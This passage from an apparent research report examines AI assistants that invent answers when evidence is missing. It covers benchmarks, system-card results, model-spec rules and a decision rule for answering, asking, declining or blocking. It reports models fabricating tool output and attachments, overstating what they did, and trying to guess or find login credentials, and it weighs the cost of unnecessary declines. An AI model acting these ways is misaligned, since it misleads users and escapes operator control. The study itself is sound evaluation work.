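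Luck also affects the researchers' remedy, B-Clean, which discards every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it discarded 77% of MicroVQA. But if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on about 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³), so many of the discarded questions may have been sound. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. This is partly to be expected, because B-Clean keeps only questions that the model has already answered incorrectly without the image. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

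### Why GPT-5 did so much better on charts

OpenAI had run a similar test seven months earlier. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so only 9% of the time. But GPT-5 was among the models that averaged over 60% on Phantom-0.

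| | Phantom-0 | CharXiv without images |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Asadi and colleagues | OpenAI |
| Questions | 200 open questions in 20 categories | Questions about scientific charts |
| Model settings | With and without extended thinking, through the API | GPT-5 with thinking |
| Counted as a failure | Any reply that neither mentions a missing image nor shows uncertainty | A confident answer about the missing image |
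| Result | Over 60% on average | o3 86.7%, GPT-5 9% |

Differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. A chart question often depends on a particular value or line, which is hard to guess from the wording, whereas a model can easily name a plausible bird or painting. But o3 answered the same chart questions almost every time, so a hard-to-guess answer is not enough to make a model decline.

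Thinking time is another possible explanation for the difference. OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with thinking, which works through a problem before it replies and so has a chance to notice that there is no chart. Asadi and colleagues also tested versions with little or no thinking. But thinking time can't fully explain the difference either, because o3 is also a reasoning model.

The judging rules may also differ more than the table suggests. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the prompts or the criteria for counting an answer as confident. If its judge and the Phantom-0 judge treated mildly hedged answers differently, the rates would shift, though probably not by 50 points.

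The remaining possible explanation is training. OpenAI says that reasoning models can learn during training to be overconfident or to lie about having completed a task, and that it worked on making GPT-5 more honest about impossible tasks and missing tools. If this work included examples much like the CharXiv test, GPT-5 might have learned to notice missing charts but not missing X-rays. This is plausible because, in the retraining experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, a model learned to decline mainly for the kind of missing evidence it had practised on. But OpenAI doesn't describe the training examples, so this explanation remains a guess.

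OpenAI gave o3 and GPT-5 the same questions, so comparing those models is more reliable than comparing the two studies. The difference between the models is good evidence that a developer can greatly reduce at least one kind of mirage within a single generation of models. The size of the gap between GPT-5's results on the two tests remains unexplained. Narrowing down the cause would require running GPT-5 on both sets of questions with the same thinking setting and the same judge.

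### Missing tools and missing attachments

Anthropic has tested a wider range of cases in which evidence is missing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one underlying model released in June, separates *factual hallucinations* (errors about the world) from *situational hallucinations* (errors about the model's own situation). Two sets of 500 prompts measure situational hallucinations.

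In the unavailable-tool set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file, execute a command or query a database, but the model has no tool to do so. The model fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe that it used a tool. In the missing-reference set, the prompt refers to something that isn't there, such as an attachment, an earlier conversation or the contents of an unfilled template slot. The model should ask for what is missing, and it fails if it invents it.

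| Model | No fabrication, unavailable tool | No fabrication, missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each figure is about three points, so the differences between 85%, 87% and 89% could be due to chance. Mythos 5's drop on missing references is too large to explain that way. Mythos 5 fabricated something in 18% of cases, about twice as often as either Opus model.

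None of these figures estimates how often the models fabricate in everyday use. Anthropic built the unavailable-tool set from prompts on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had fabricated output, so the prompts are harder than usual. The table leaves out Opus 4.6 because this selection makes comparing it with the other models unfair.

Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's results to a general tendency to attempt an answer, which helps on knowledge questions and hurts when something is missing. This explanation fits the comparison with Opus 4.8, which declines more often on both kinds of test, but it fits Mythos Preview less well. Mythos Preview answered knowledge questions wrongly about as often as Mythos 5 did, yet scored 12 points higher on missing references, so something more specific than a willingness to answer must have changed between the two models.

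Other tests in the same document show that a model can admit ignorance in one situation but not in another. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the exact command to run a program it had never seen in training, with no way to look it up, the model admitted every time that it didn't know. But it invented tool output in 13% of the unavailable-tool cases, which a developer who ran only the command test would have missed.

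Anthropic also tests whether a model stays honest when a question is reworded. It asks directly about something made up ("Does X exist?"), then asks a question that assumes X is real ("How is X usually applied?"). The model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, and Mythos 5 came second. A similar test for missing evidence could pair "Can you see a photo?" with "What does this photo show?"

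The two sets of 500 prompts are absent from the later honesty tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and from the summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5's honesty tests that Anthropic (2026) published in October. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, also omits them but gives a score for *input hallucination*, which means inventing or seriously misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier messages. One AI model probed Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another scored its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models.

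That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 has reversed Mythos 5's decline on missing references, because the score combines inventing a missing file with misreading one that was provided. The score is also an average over all the sessions, including many in which the problem was unlikely to arise, so Anthropic recommends using such scores only to compare models.

The September document reports a more worrying result. Anthropic gave its models tasks on a computer that showed a login screen, without giving them the password, and every model tried to guess or find credentials in every task. Anthropic traced the habit to training tasks that had the same flaw and rewarded models for getting past the login. Guessing a password is an action, not an unsupported answer, but the case is direct evidence that rewards can teach a model to guess when it should report that something is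 missing.

### Questions that have no answer, and facts the model doesn't know

The largest test of whether models decline to answer is *AbstentionBench*, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues released in June 2025. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions. Some have no known answer, leave out needed details or rest on a false premise. Others are matters of opinion or depend on outdated information. The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones.

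They also found that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step, made models worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it focuses on. A likely reason is that nearly all the training problems have answers, so a model is never rewarded for pointing out that one can't be solved. A carefully written system prompt helped but didn't remove the weakness.

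Reasoning does not always make models worse at this. Both o3 and GPT-5 with thinking are reasoning models, but o3's rate on CharXiv was 86.7% and GPT-5's was 9%. What the training rewards probably matters more than whether the model reasons. The AbstentionBench results also come from models that are now more than a year old.

For current models, the most useful figures come from a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers business, law, health, software and other fields. It reports three numbers for each model:

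- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. The rest of these are partial answers and declines.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and declining costs nothing.

Around the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

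These figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong, since 68 − 22 = 46. It therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of the questions that it didn't get right. Carbon's figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
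|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 (the net score) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Kalai and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer rewards answering whenever a model is more than 50% sure. That is far too lenient for a question about a stove or a chest X-ray, though it may suit a quiz. A model can also get a high net score while guessing often. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) noted that Claude Fable 5 came first on the version of the index used in June but ranked only 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

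AA-Omniscience tests how a model handles missing knowledge. Its questions have answers that a model can learn in training, so it doesn't test how a model handles missing perception, such as being unable to see a user's stove. Anthropic's results suggest that one model can handle missing knowledge better than another but missing perception worse. Mythos 5 had better net scores than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on all four of the company's knowledge tests but did worse than both on missing references. An operator choosing a model for a product with a camera or file uploads should therefore not rely on AA-Omniscience alone. Tests of whether an assistant sticks to its operator's purpose, such as OffTopicEval, are even less relevant to missing perception.

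### A paired test for a developer's own product

A developer can use a paired test to measure how often its own product answers without evidence. It can't learn this from published results, because the system prompt, the tools and the way the product handles a failed upload all affect the outcome. The developer collects questions that users really ask and prepares two versions of each, one with the evidence and one without, leaving the user's wording unchanged.

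| Kind | With the evidence | Without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No sense | "Is my stove on?" with the stove connected | The same question with no connection |
| Missing input | "What does this photo show?" with the photo | The same question after a failed upload |
| Missing tool | "Time my mile" with a clock | The same request without a clock |
| Missing information | "Who is the CEO?" with a page that names the CEO | The same question with a page about products |

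An assistant can't do well on paired questions by always answering or always declining, because it would fail at least one version of every pair. The developer should count unsupported answers among the versions without evidence and false declines among the versions with it. Wrong answers to the versions with evidence should be counted separately, because they are ordinary errors.

The developer should test the finished product, not just the bare model, because the apps and the API behaved differently in the Stanford study. The test should also simulate realistic failures. For example, if the product gives the model a count of attached files, some test cases should include a wrong count.

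Testers need to write a scoring rule before the test begins. An unsupported answer fails even if it happens to be true. "Your stove is off" fails, and "I can't check your stove from here" passes. "Your stove is probably off" is harder to score. It would pass under the Phantom-0 rule because it shows uncertainty, but a strict developer would fail it because it doesn't tell the user that the assistant has no information about the stove.

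If another model does the scoring, people need to check a sample of its verdicts, including replies it passed. At the 60% confirmation rate that Ahmed and colleagues found, about seven of 12 flagged replies would be real failures. But if 2% of the 288 replies the model passed were also failures, it would have missed about six more.

Suppose the checks are done and the assistant gave 12 unsupported answers to 300 questions without evidence. The observed rate p is 12/300, or 4%. Another 300 questions would probably give a slightly different figure, so the developer needs a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for small percentages, is

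[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.04 and n = 300, it runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. The true rate could plausibly be as low as one in 43 or as high as one in 15.

The same calculation applies to the other half of each pair. If the assistant declined 24 of the 300 questions it could have answered, the rate of false declines is 8%, with an interval from 5.4% to 11.6%. A developer who saw only the 4% might try to lower it further without noticing that the rate of false declines was already twice as high.

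An overall failure rate can also hide a higher rate for one kind of pair. If the 300 pairs include 75 of each kind in the table, and ten of the 12 failures involve missing photos, then the failure rate for missing photos is 13%, with an interval from about 7% to 23%. The other three kinds together have two failures in 225 pairs.

If the assistant gives no unsupported answers to 300 test questions, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is r, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for r = 1% and about 22% for r = 0.5%. A rate of 0.5% could therefore plausibly go undetected. At a rate of 1%, a product that receives 100,000 such questions a day would give about 1,000 unsupported answers daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without a failure.

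These calculations assume that the questions are independent and resemble what users ask. Three hundred rewordings of ten basic questions provide much less information than 300 different questions. Repeating each question helps find replies that vary, but 300 questions asked three times each still count as 300 questions, not 900.

The developer can rerun the same pairs after changing the product. Suppose failures fall from 12 to six because eight questions that failed now pass and two that passed now fail. Only ten results changed, and if the product change made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, would still occur about 11% of the time. The developer should therefore test more pairs before relying on the improvement.

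To estimate how many users are affected, the developer also needs to know how often evidence is missing. If it is missing in one conversation out of 200, and the assistant then gives an unsupported answer 4% of the time, the problem affects one conversation in 5,000. OpenAI has measured a broader category of behaviour, deception, in a large sample of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. It found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses.

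## Choosing between answering, asking, declining and blocking

A paired test measures how often an assistant answers without evidence, but it doesn't determine what the assistant should do instead. The assistant could ask the user for the missing evidence or decline to answer. The developer could also block the question, which Landymore came close to recommending after Husk's video.

### The case for blocking

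The best reason to block these questions is that users can't tell when the answer is wrong. Someone who asks about their stove from a train can't check the reply. An invented reading also looks the same as a real one. When GPT-5 reported on a chest X-ray that nobody had sent, a patient could not have known from the report that the upload had failed.

Developers who rely on user feedback will therefore hear far more about false declines than about unsupported answers. People notice when an assistant declines to answer, but they rarely notice an invented answer unless they deliberately test for one, as Husk did. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and credit user feedback for the changes. The update also made answers more accurate, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI sacrificed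 accuracy to make conversations smoother.

A model that reliably declines to answer when it has no evidence protects the user as well as a block would. Errors that users can't see are a reason to stop unsupported answers, but they favour blocking only where the model often fails to decline.

The developer also knows which sensors and tools the product has, but the user may not. OpenAI (2025) makes a similar point in the October 2025 Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave: users may not know what instructions a developer has given the model or which parts of a long conversation it can still see. It seems unfair to expect users to ask only answerable questions, and a developer who knows that a product has no clock could block requests for a timer.

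OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion, and the developer can use the same knowledge more easily by adding a line to the system prompt stating that the product has no clock, no camera and no connection to the user's home. The model can then explain the problem in its reply. That may not be enough, since Ai2 got mixed results when it used a system prompt to tell models which requests not to comply with. The developer's knowledge is also limited, because it knows that its app accepts photos but not whether tonight's photo shows the stove's controls.

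The remaining argument is that a fixed rule is predictable. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* argues that rules for a model should help users and developers predict what it will do and judge, before they use it, whether it suits their purpose. The rules should also have a clear scope, so that people seldom wonder whether one applies. The paper is about rules that the model itself follows, but a filter outside the model seems to meet these standards even better, because it returns the same notice every time, while a model may decline a question once and answer it the next time.

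However, a filter is predictable mainly to the person who wrote it. If it blocks "Is my stove on?" but misses "Did I leave the burner going?", users will find it more erratic than a model that declines both. The rule "Block questions about the user's surroundings" also fails Forethought's test of clear scope, because whether a question requires a view of the room depends on what the user has already told the assistant. The rule "If no image arrived, don't describe one" passes that test. The predictability argument is much stronger for rules about the state of the product, which software can check, than for rules about the subject of a question.

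### What a block would lose

Whether an assistant has the evidence to answer a question can change within minutes. Suppose a user asks about the stove, learns that the assistant can't see it, and sends a photo. The user may then repeat the question word for word, and the assistant now has evidence. A filter that reads only the latest message would treat both questions the same way.

OpenAI's guidance for its models relies heavily on this kind of context. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec has a new section called "Consider context carefully", according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The 2025 edition already instructed the model to assume that earlier messages were still relevant where plausible, and to consider the amount of time between messages, which it can do only if the product supplies timestamps. A blocking filter could also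 read the whole conversation, but it would have to judge whether the conversation contains enough evidence, which is the same judgment the model was getting wrong.

Blocking also stops the assistant from drawing inferences from what the user describes. Suppose someone writes that the stove knob points to the right, they hear a hiss and the kitchen smells of gas. The assistant can't see the stove, but it has enough information to tell them to leave, avoid using switches or flames, and call the gas emergency line from outside. A filter that blocks questions about the state of a stove might instead return a notice that the assistant has no camera. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. This kind of block could easily break that commitment.

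The opposite risk is that the assistant reads too much into a description. An example in the 2026 Spec, which Infobae recounts, suggests how to limit this. A model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption clear and lets them correct it. Similarly, an assistant could reply that the burner is off if the knob points straight up and if that is its off position, both of which the user can check.

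Requests for fiction are simpler to handle because nobody mistakes the invented answer for a factual report. A novelist may ask what a detective sees on entering a room, or a child may ask an assistant to pretend it is a pirate with a spyglass. The assistant should answer these requests, but word-matching filters would block many of them.

Joke questions are harder to handle because the person asking doesn't say they are joking. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) argues that the famous "stupid" answers of AI systems are in one sense correct. Someone who asks how many rocks to eat each day already knows the answer and wants an absurd reply to enjoy and show to others, so a developer who "fixes" the reply disappoints them. Once a query is a well-known joke, Sarkar argues, it is sensible to assume that people who type it are taking part in the joke and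 don't need the information.

Husk fits this account well. He knew he hadn't run a mile, and a polite explanation that ChatGPT had no clock would have made a poor video. But Sarkar's argument applies to answers whose absurdity is obvious to everyone who shares the joke, and he concedes that subtler errors may mislead people who sincerely want an answer. The times ChatGPT gave Husk were absurd only to someone who knew he hadn't run, and "Your stove is off" wouldn't seem absurd to anyone. Since the joker and the sincere user may type the same words, the assistant has to weigh the risk of spoiling a joke against the risk of creating a false belief, and for most questions in this report the false belief is worse.

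Sarkar also objects to researchers using stupid answers to motivate improvements in AI systems, because this can distract from real failures. That is a fair warning about Husk's video, which shows a comedian trying to fool a chatbot, but the tests with missing X-rays and missing files don't depend on the video.

Sam Altman has made a more commercial argument against excessive caution. In September 2023, at the software company Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, he said that a developer could get a model never to say anything it wasn't completely sure about, but that the model would then lose the magic people like. This is a good objection to demanding certainty everywhere, because people use assistants for brainstorming, drafting and rough estimates, and a model that answered only when certain would be nearly useless for these tasks. The objection is weak when the evidence is missing, since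 creative users lose nothing if an assistant tells them that a photo failed to upload. Altman's company also benefits when people find its product charming, so his remark is better evidence of what developers fear losing than of what users would miss.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish rules that favour declining and asking over silence or invention. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A model that has no clock but says it timed a run would violate all three parts.

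The previous version, from August 2026, dealt with the subject more directly. According to OpenAI's release notes, it clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change applies to questions like "What does this photo show?" when no photo arrived, and the second to claims like "I definitely have a time capability." In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the October text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

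Under an older rule in the 2025 edition, the model should say explicitly when an instruction is beyond its capabilities, then attempt the remaining instructions. If someone asks the assistant to time a mile and suggest a training plan, it should therefore say that it can't time the mile and then suggest a plan.

Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Operators therefore have plenty of room to narrow what an assistant will discuss. The 2025 edition of the rulebook justifies this freedom on the expectation that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out in an open market. That may work when an operator blocks questions outside the assistant's purpose, because users can see the restriction and go elsewhere. Market pressure is much weaker on an operator whose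 assistant makes things up, since its customers can't easily tell.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its counterpart to the Model Spec, in January 2026. Under it, Claude should be *calibrated*, which means expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should acknowledge when it lacks knowledge. These norms apply to sincere assertions, so a story, role-play or persuasive essay written on request doesn't count as a lie.

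Claude's constitution lets operators restrict what Claude helps with, but whatever they instruct, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. A silent block outside the model would leave users without that information. The constitution also warns against treating an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution differ more in style than in how they treat missing evidence. Thezvi describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. Neither gives a number for how sure a model should be before it answers. Models also fall short of both documents. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Claude Mythos 5, released five months after the constitution, still invented missing material in some of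 Anthropic's tests.

### When an answer is worth the risk

A simple calculation can supply the missing number. Suppose a right answer is worth b to the user, a wrong answer costs c, and declining is worth d. If the assistant has probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c.

Answering is better than declining when this exceeds d. Adding c to both sides and collecting the terms in p gives p(b + c) > c + d, so the assistant should answer only if

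p > (c + d)/(b + c).

The threshold rises with the harm an error does and the value of declining, and it falls as a right answer becomes more valuable. If declining is worth as much as a right answer, the threshold is 100% and the assistant should answer only when it is certain. Setting b = 1 and d = 0 gives c/(1 + c), the threshold behind the grading penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

For a trivial question, such as which of two actors is older, let b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0. The threshold is 1/2, so the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. For a question about a gas stove, let b = 1 again, but let c = 50, because a wrong answer could lead to a fire, and d = 0.2, because declining prompts the user to check in some other way. The threshold is then 50.2/51, or about 98%.

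| Question | b | c | d | Answer only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two actors is older | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| "Is my stove on?", reply "off" | 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 98% |
| "Is my stove on?", reply "on" | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 60% |

The last row is there because the two possible errors about a stove aren't equally bad. A building may burn down if the assistant says a lit burner is off, while someone who is told that a cold burner is on makes an unnecessary trip home. The assistant can therefore warn people on fairly weak evidence but needs very strong evidence to reassure them.

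The rule has the same flaw as error penalties when applied carelessly. If 99% of stoves are off at any moment, an assistant that replies "off" without any evidence meets the threshold.

Reconsidering b, the value of a right answer, solves this problem. The user already knows that most stoves are off and is asking because theirs might be on. A reply that would be the same either way doesn't help them find out. A right answer is therefore worth 1 only if it depends on the state of the stove. Otherwise b is close to zero and the threshold becomes 50.2/50, which is more than 100%, so no degree of confidence justifies the reply. The requirement that an answer rest on evidence thus follows from the calculation, as long as whoever chooses the numbers gives no credit for empty reassurance.

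### Who sets the numbers

Nobody can look up c, the harm a wrong answer about a stove would do. The user knows whether they are idly curious or standing at an airport gate. The operator of a cooking app knows that its customers have gas hobs, and the model developer sees errors across thousands of products. Neighbours in the same building also have a stake in the answer, though they aren't part of the conversation. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that an assistant must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. For the stove, c therefore can't simply be whatever the user is willing to risk.

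A workable division of authority would let the model developer set cautious defaults for dangerous subjects and let operators have the assistant treat errors as more serious in their own products. Users could then ask for a guess where only they would bear the consequences. OpenAI's order of authority is roughly similar, with developers (its term for operators) working within OpenAI's limits and users within the developers'.

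Letting the model guess the user's values is riskier. The 2026 Spec warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency, in a passage that thezvi quotes. It says the model should raise considerations the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. Blocking a low-stakes question is hard to reconcile with this, because the user can't decide that a rough guess is good enough.

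In practice, no developer will assign b, c and d to every question. Three or four bands would usually be enough, and the exact numbers matter less than they seem to. For example, reducing the penalty for a wrong answer about the stove from 50 to 25 lowers the threshold only from 98.4% to 96.9%.

### How a model would know its chance of being right

The rule is useful only if the model can estimate p fairly well. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models could estimate fairly well whether an answer they had proposed was true. They also trained models to predict whether they would be able to answer a question, and the predicted probability rose when relevant source material was in the context. The predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task, which is a concern for a product whose users ask new kinds of question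 every day.

Further training can also make a model's estimates less accurate. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but much less closely after the training that turned it into an assistant. These are old models, but the signal that Nguyen and colleagues found more recently inside ten open models also falls far short of what a 98% threshold requires, though it is far better than chance.

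Small errors in p matter a great deal when the penalty for a mistake is large. Suppose a model believes it is 99% likely to be right about the gas stove. Answering then seems to be worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, more than the 0.2 for declining. If its real accuracy is 97%, answering is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 50 = −0.53, so two percentage points of overconfidence lead the model to answer when it should decline. The same overconfidence about the two actors would lower the value of answering by only 0.04.

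Asking twice, a safeguard Kalai and colleagues tested, works best for facts like birthdays, where each guess is different. It works less well for questions like whether a setting is on or off, because an assistant that guesses "off" will probably guess "off" again.

When the problem is a missing sense or input, a developer can avoid most of this difficulty by splitting the decision into two steps. The first is to check whether the context contains any evidence about the question, such as a photo, a sensor reading or a description from the user. If it doesn't, the assistant shouldn't answer, even if the model's confidence is high. If it does, the model then needs to estimate how likely it is to read that evidence correctly. The first step is often a factual check that software can do, at least for attachments and tools, but the second always requires judgment.

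### When to ask

Asking is worth considering whenever the user could supply the missing information. Thezvi quotes an example from the 2026 Spec in which a user tells the model to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby, and an old order confirmation in the available context mentions a severe peanut allergy. According to the Spec, the model should mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. Placing the order without comment would be a bad response, and so would silently ordering the dish without peanuts. Thezvi agrees with the principle but finds the example poorly chosen, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it.

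Thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The decision rule can help with those. Suppose the user would respond to a request for a photo with probability r, and asking costs k in time and irritation. If the photo arrives, the assistant can give an answer worth V. If it doesn't, the assistant declines. Asking is then worth

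r × V + (1 − r) × d − k,

which is better than declining at once when r × (V − d) > k.

For the gas stove, suppose that a clear photo makes the assistant 99.9% likely to be right. Then V = 0.999 − 0.001 × 50 = 0.949. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, asking is worthwhile when r exceeds 0.05/0.749, or about 7%, so the assistant should ask for a photo even if there is only a small chance that the user is at home. If the user has written that they are on a train, r is practically zero, and asking for a photo would ignore what they wrote. It would be better to ask whether anyone else is at home.

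In the case of the two actors, an assistant that is 90% sure which film the user means gains very little from asking. It should answer and state its assumption. Asking every time would draw out a quick exchange, and if an operator trained a model to ask about everything, users might stop answering.

### When blocking pays

The same numbers give a rough test for blocking. A filter blocks every question it catches, including some the assistant could have answered. It also replaces a tailored decline with a standard notice, which is probably worth less. Suppose the notice is worth 0.1, half as much as a good decline.

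Without the filter, a share s of the caught questions have evidence, and the assistant answers those with an average value of 0.949. For the rest, it gives an unsupported answer at a rate u and declines otherwise. If 5% of the stoves people ask about are on, an unsupported "off" is worth −0.05 × 50 = −2.5, with no credit for being right by luck. The average value of leaving the questions unblocked is

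0.949s + (1 − s) × [0.2(1 − u) − 2.5u].

Blocking pays when this falls below 0.1. The table gives the rate of unsupported answers at which that happens.

| Share of caught questions that had evidence | Blocking pays if the unsupported-answer rate exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 75% | 98% |

The inputs are invented, so the pattern matters more than the percentages. If only 1% of the stoves were on, the figure in the first row would be 14%. In a text-only product where users rarely describe their stoves, there is a strong case for a block if the model makes things up as often as the models in the Stanford test did. That case disappears if the model declines reliably or if many users provide their own evidence. The calculation slightly overstates how well the unblocked assistant performs, because it assumes that the model never declines a question it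 could have answered.

A developer can make blocking a better choice by making the filter more selective. A rule that blocks questions only when the product has no image to give the model will block almost no questions that have evidence, which puts it in the top row of the table. A rule that blocks questions containing the word "stove" could belong in any row, and would move down the table once the developer added a camera.

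### The wording of a decline

In a useful decline, the assistant names the missing evidence, explains how to get it, and offers whatever it can still say. It might tell the person on the train: "I can't see your stove or read its settings. If someone is at home, they could check that every knob is off. If your stove has an app, it may show the status. If nobody can check, I'd treat it as on." Replying only "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would leave them still worried, with no next step and no idea whether rephrasing the question would help.

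When an assistant says what is missing, it should describe the product accurately. If an upload fails in an app that accepts images, the assistant should say "No photo reached me," so the user knows to try again. A user who believes the false statement "I can't view photos" will give up. Besides pointing Husk to a stopwatch, ChatGPT could have offered to work out his pace from the result.

If the assistant has already given an unsupported answer, it also needs to withdraw that answer when it declines. Otherwise the user and the model may both rely on it later. A specific withdrawal, such as "I didn't measure that time, so please ignore it", is more useful than a general apology.

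Engineers often excuse a stupid answer by explaining the mechanism, for instance that a model doesn't process the individual letters of "strawberry" and so can't be expected to count them. In his essay, Sarkar argues that such excuses blame the user for asking a meaningless question. The tone of a decline can do the same. Telling someone "That isn't a valid question for an AI" scolds them for not knowing what sensors the product has, although only the developer could have told them.

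User studies indicate that the way an assistant words its uncertainty affects how much people rely on its answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants trusted it less, agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right. The gain seemed to come from fewer people following wrong answers, though some still did. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

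*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. If an assistant leaves out its uncertainty and says "Your stove is off," users will apparently rely on that about as much as on "I'm certain your stove is off." When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong, so a confidence label doesn't help much if the model has no sound basis for it.

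*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) showed that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations, and that longer explanations made them more confident without any gain in accuracy. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The detailed anatomy in a mirage about a missing tissue slide probably persuades people in the same way that longer explanations do.

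All three studies dealt with answers that might be wrong, and none tested how people respond when an assistant declines because it lacks the sense or input it would need to answer. Their results are still relevant to whether an assistant that declines should also offer a guess. Some of Kim's participants followed wrong answers despite the warning, so an assistant that says "I can't see your stove, but it's probably off" will reassure some users who ought to check. The assistant should leave out the guess when an error could start a fire. If the question is an actor's age, a guess labelled as one does little harm, and most people would rather have it.

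## Giving the assistant the missing sense or tool

Even a well-worded decline leaves the user without an answer, and often the developer can supply what the assistant lacks. The simplest addition is a line of text in the context, such as the time or the user's location. Connecting a clock, a stove or a camera takes more work, and sometimes the user can provide the missing information with a photo. Each addition lets the assistant answer more questions but also creates new ways to get them wrong.

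### Time and place in the context

ChatGPT's voice feature reads the time zone from the user's phone or browser to work out what "today" and "tomorrow" mean. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, still warns people to check answers that depend on the date, the time or their location. If a traveller's laptop is set to the wrong time zone, the assistant can give a wrong answer even though it has evidence for it.

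The models that Cheng and colleagues tested were poor at deciding when to fetch fresh information, even with a timestamp on every message. To check whether the problem was subtracting one timestamp from another, the researchers gave the models the elapsed time directly. Most didn't improve, and the few that did gained no more than 4%. The main difficulty therefore seems to be judging what goes stale in, say, three days, and a clock can't help with that. *ChronoState* (2026) explores giving the model the elapsed time as a separate numerical signal instead of putting it in the prompt.

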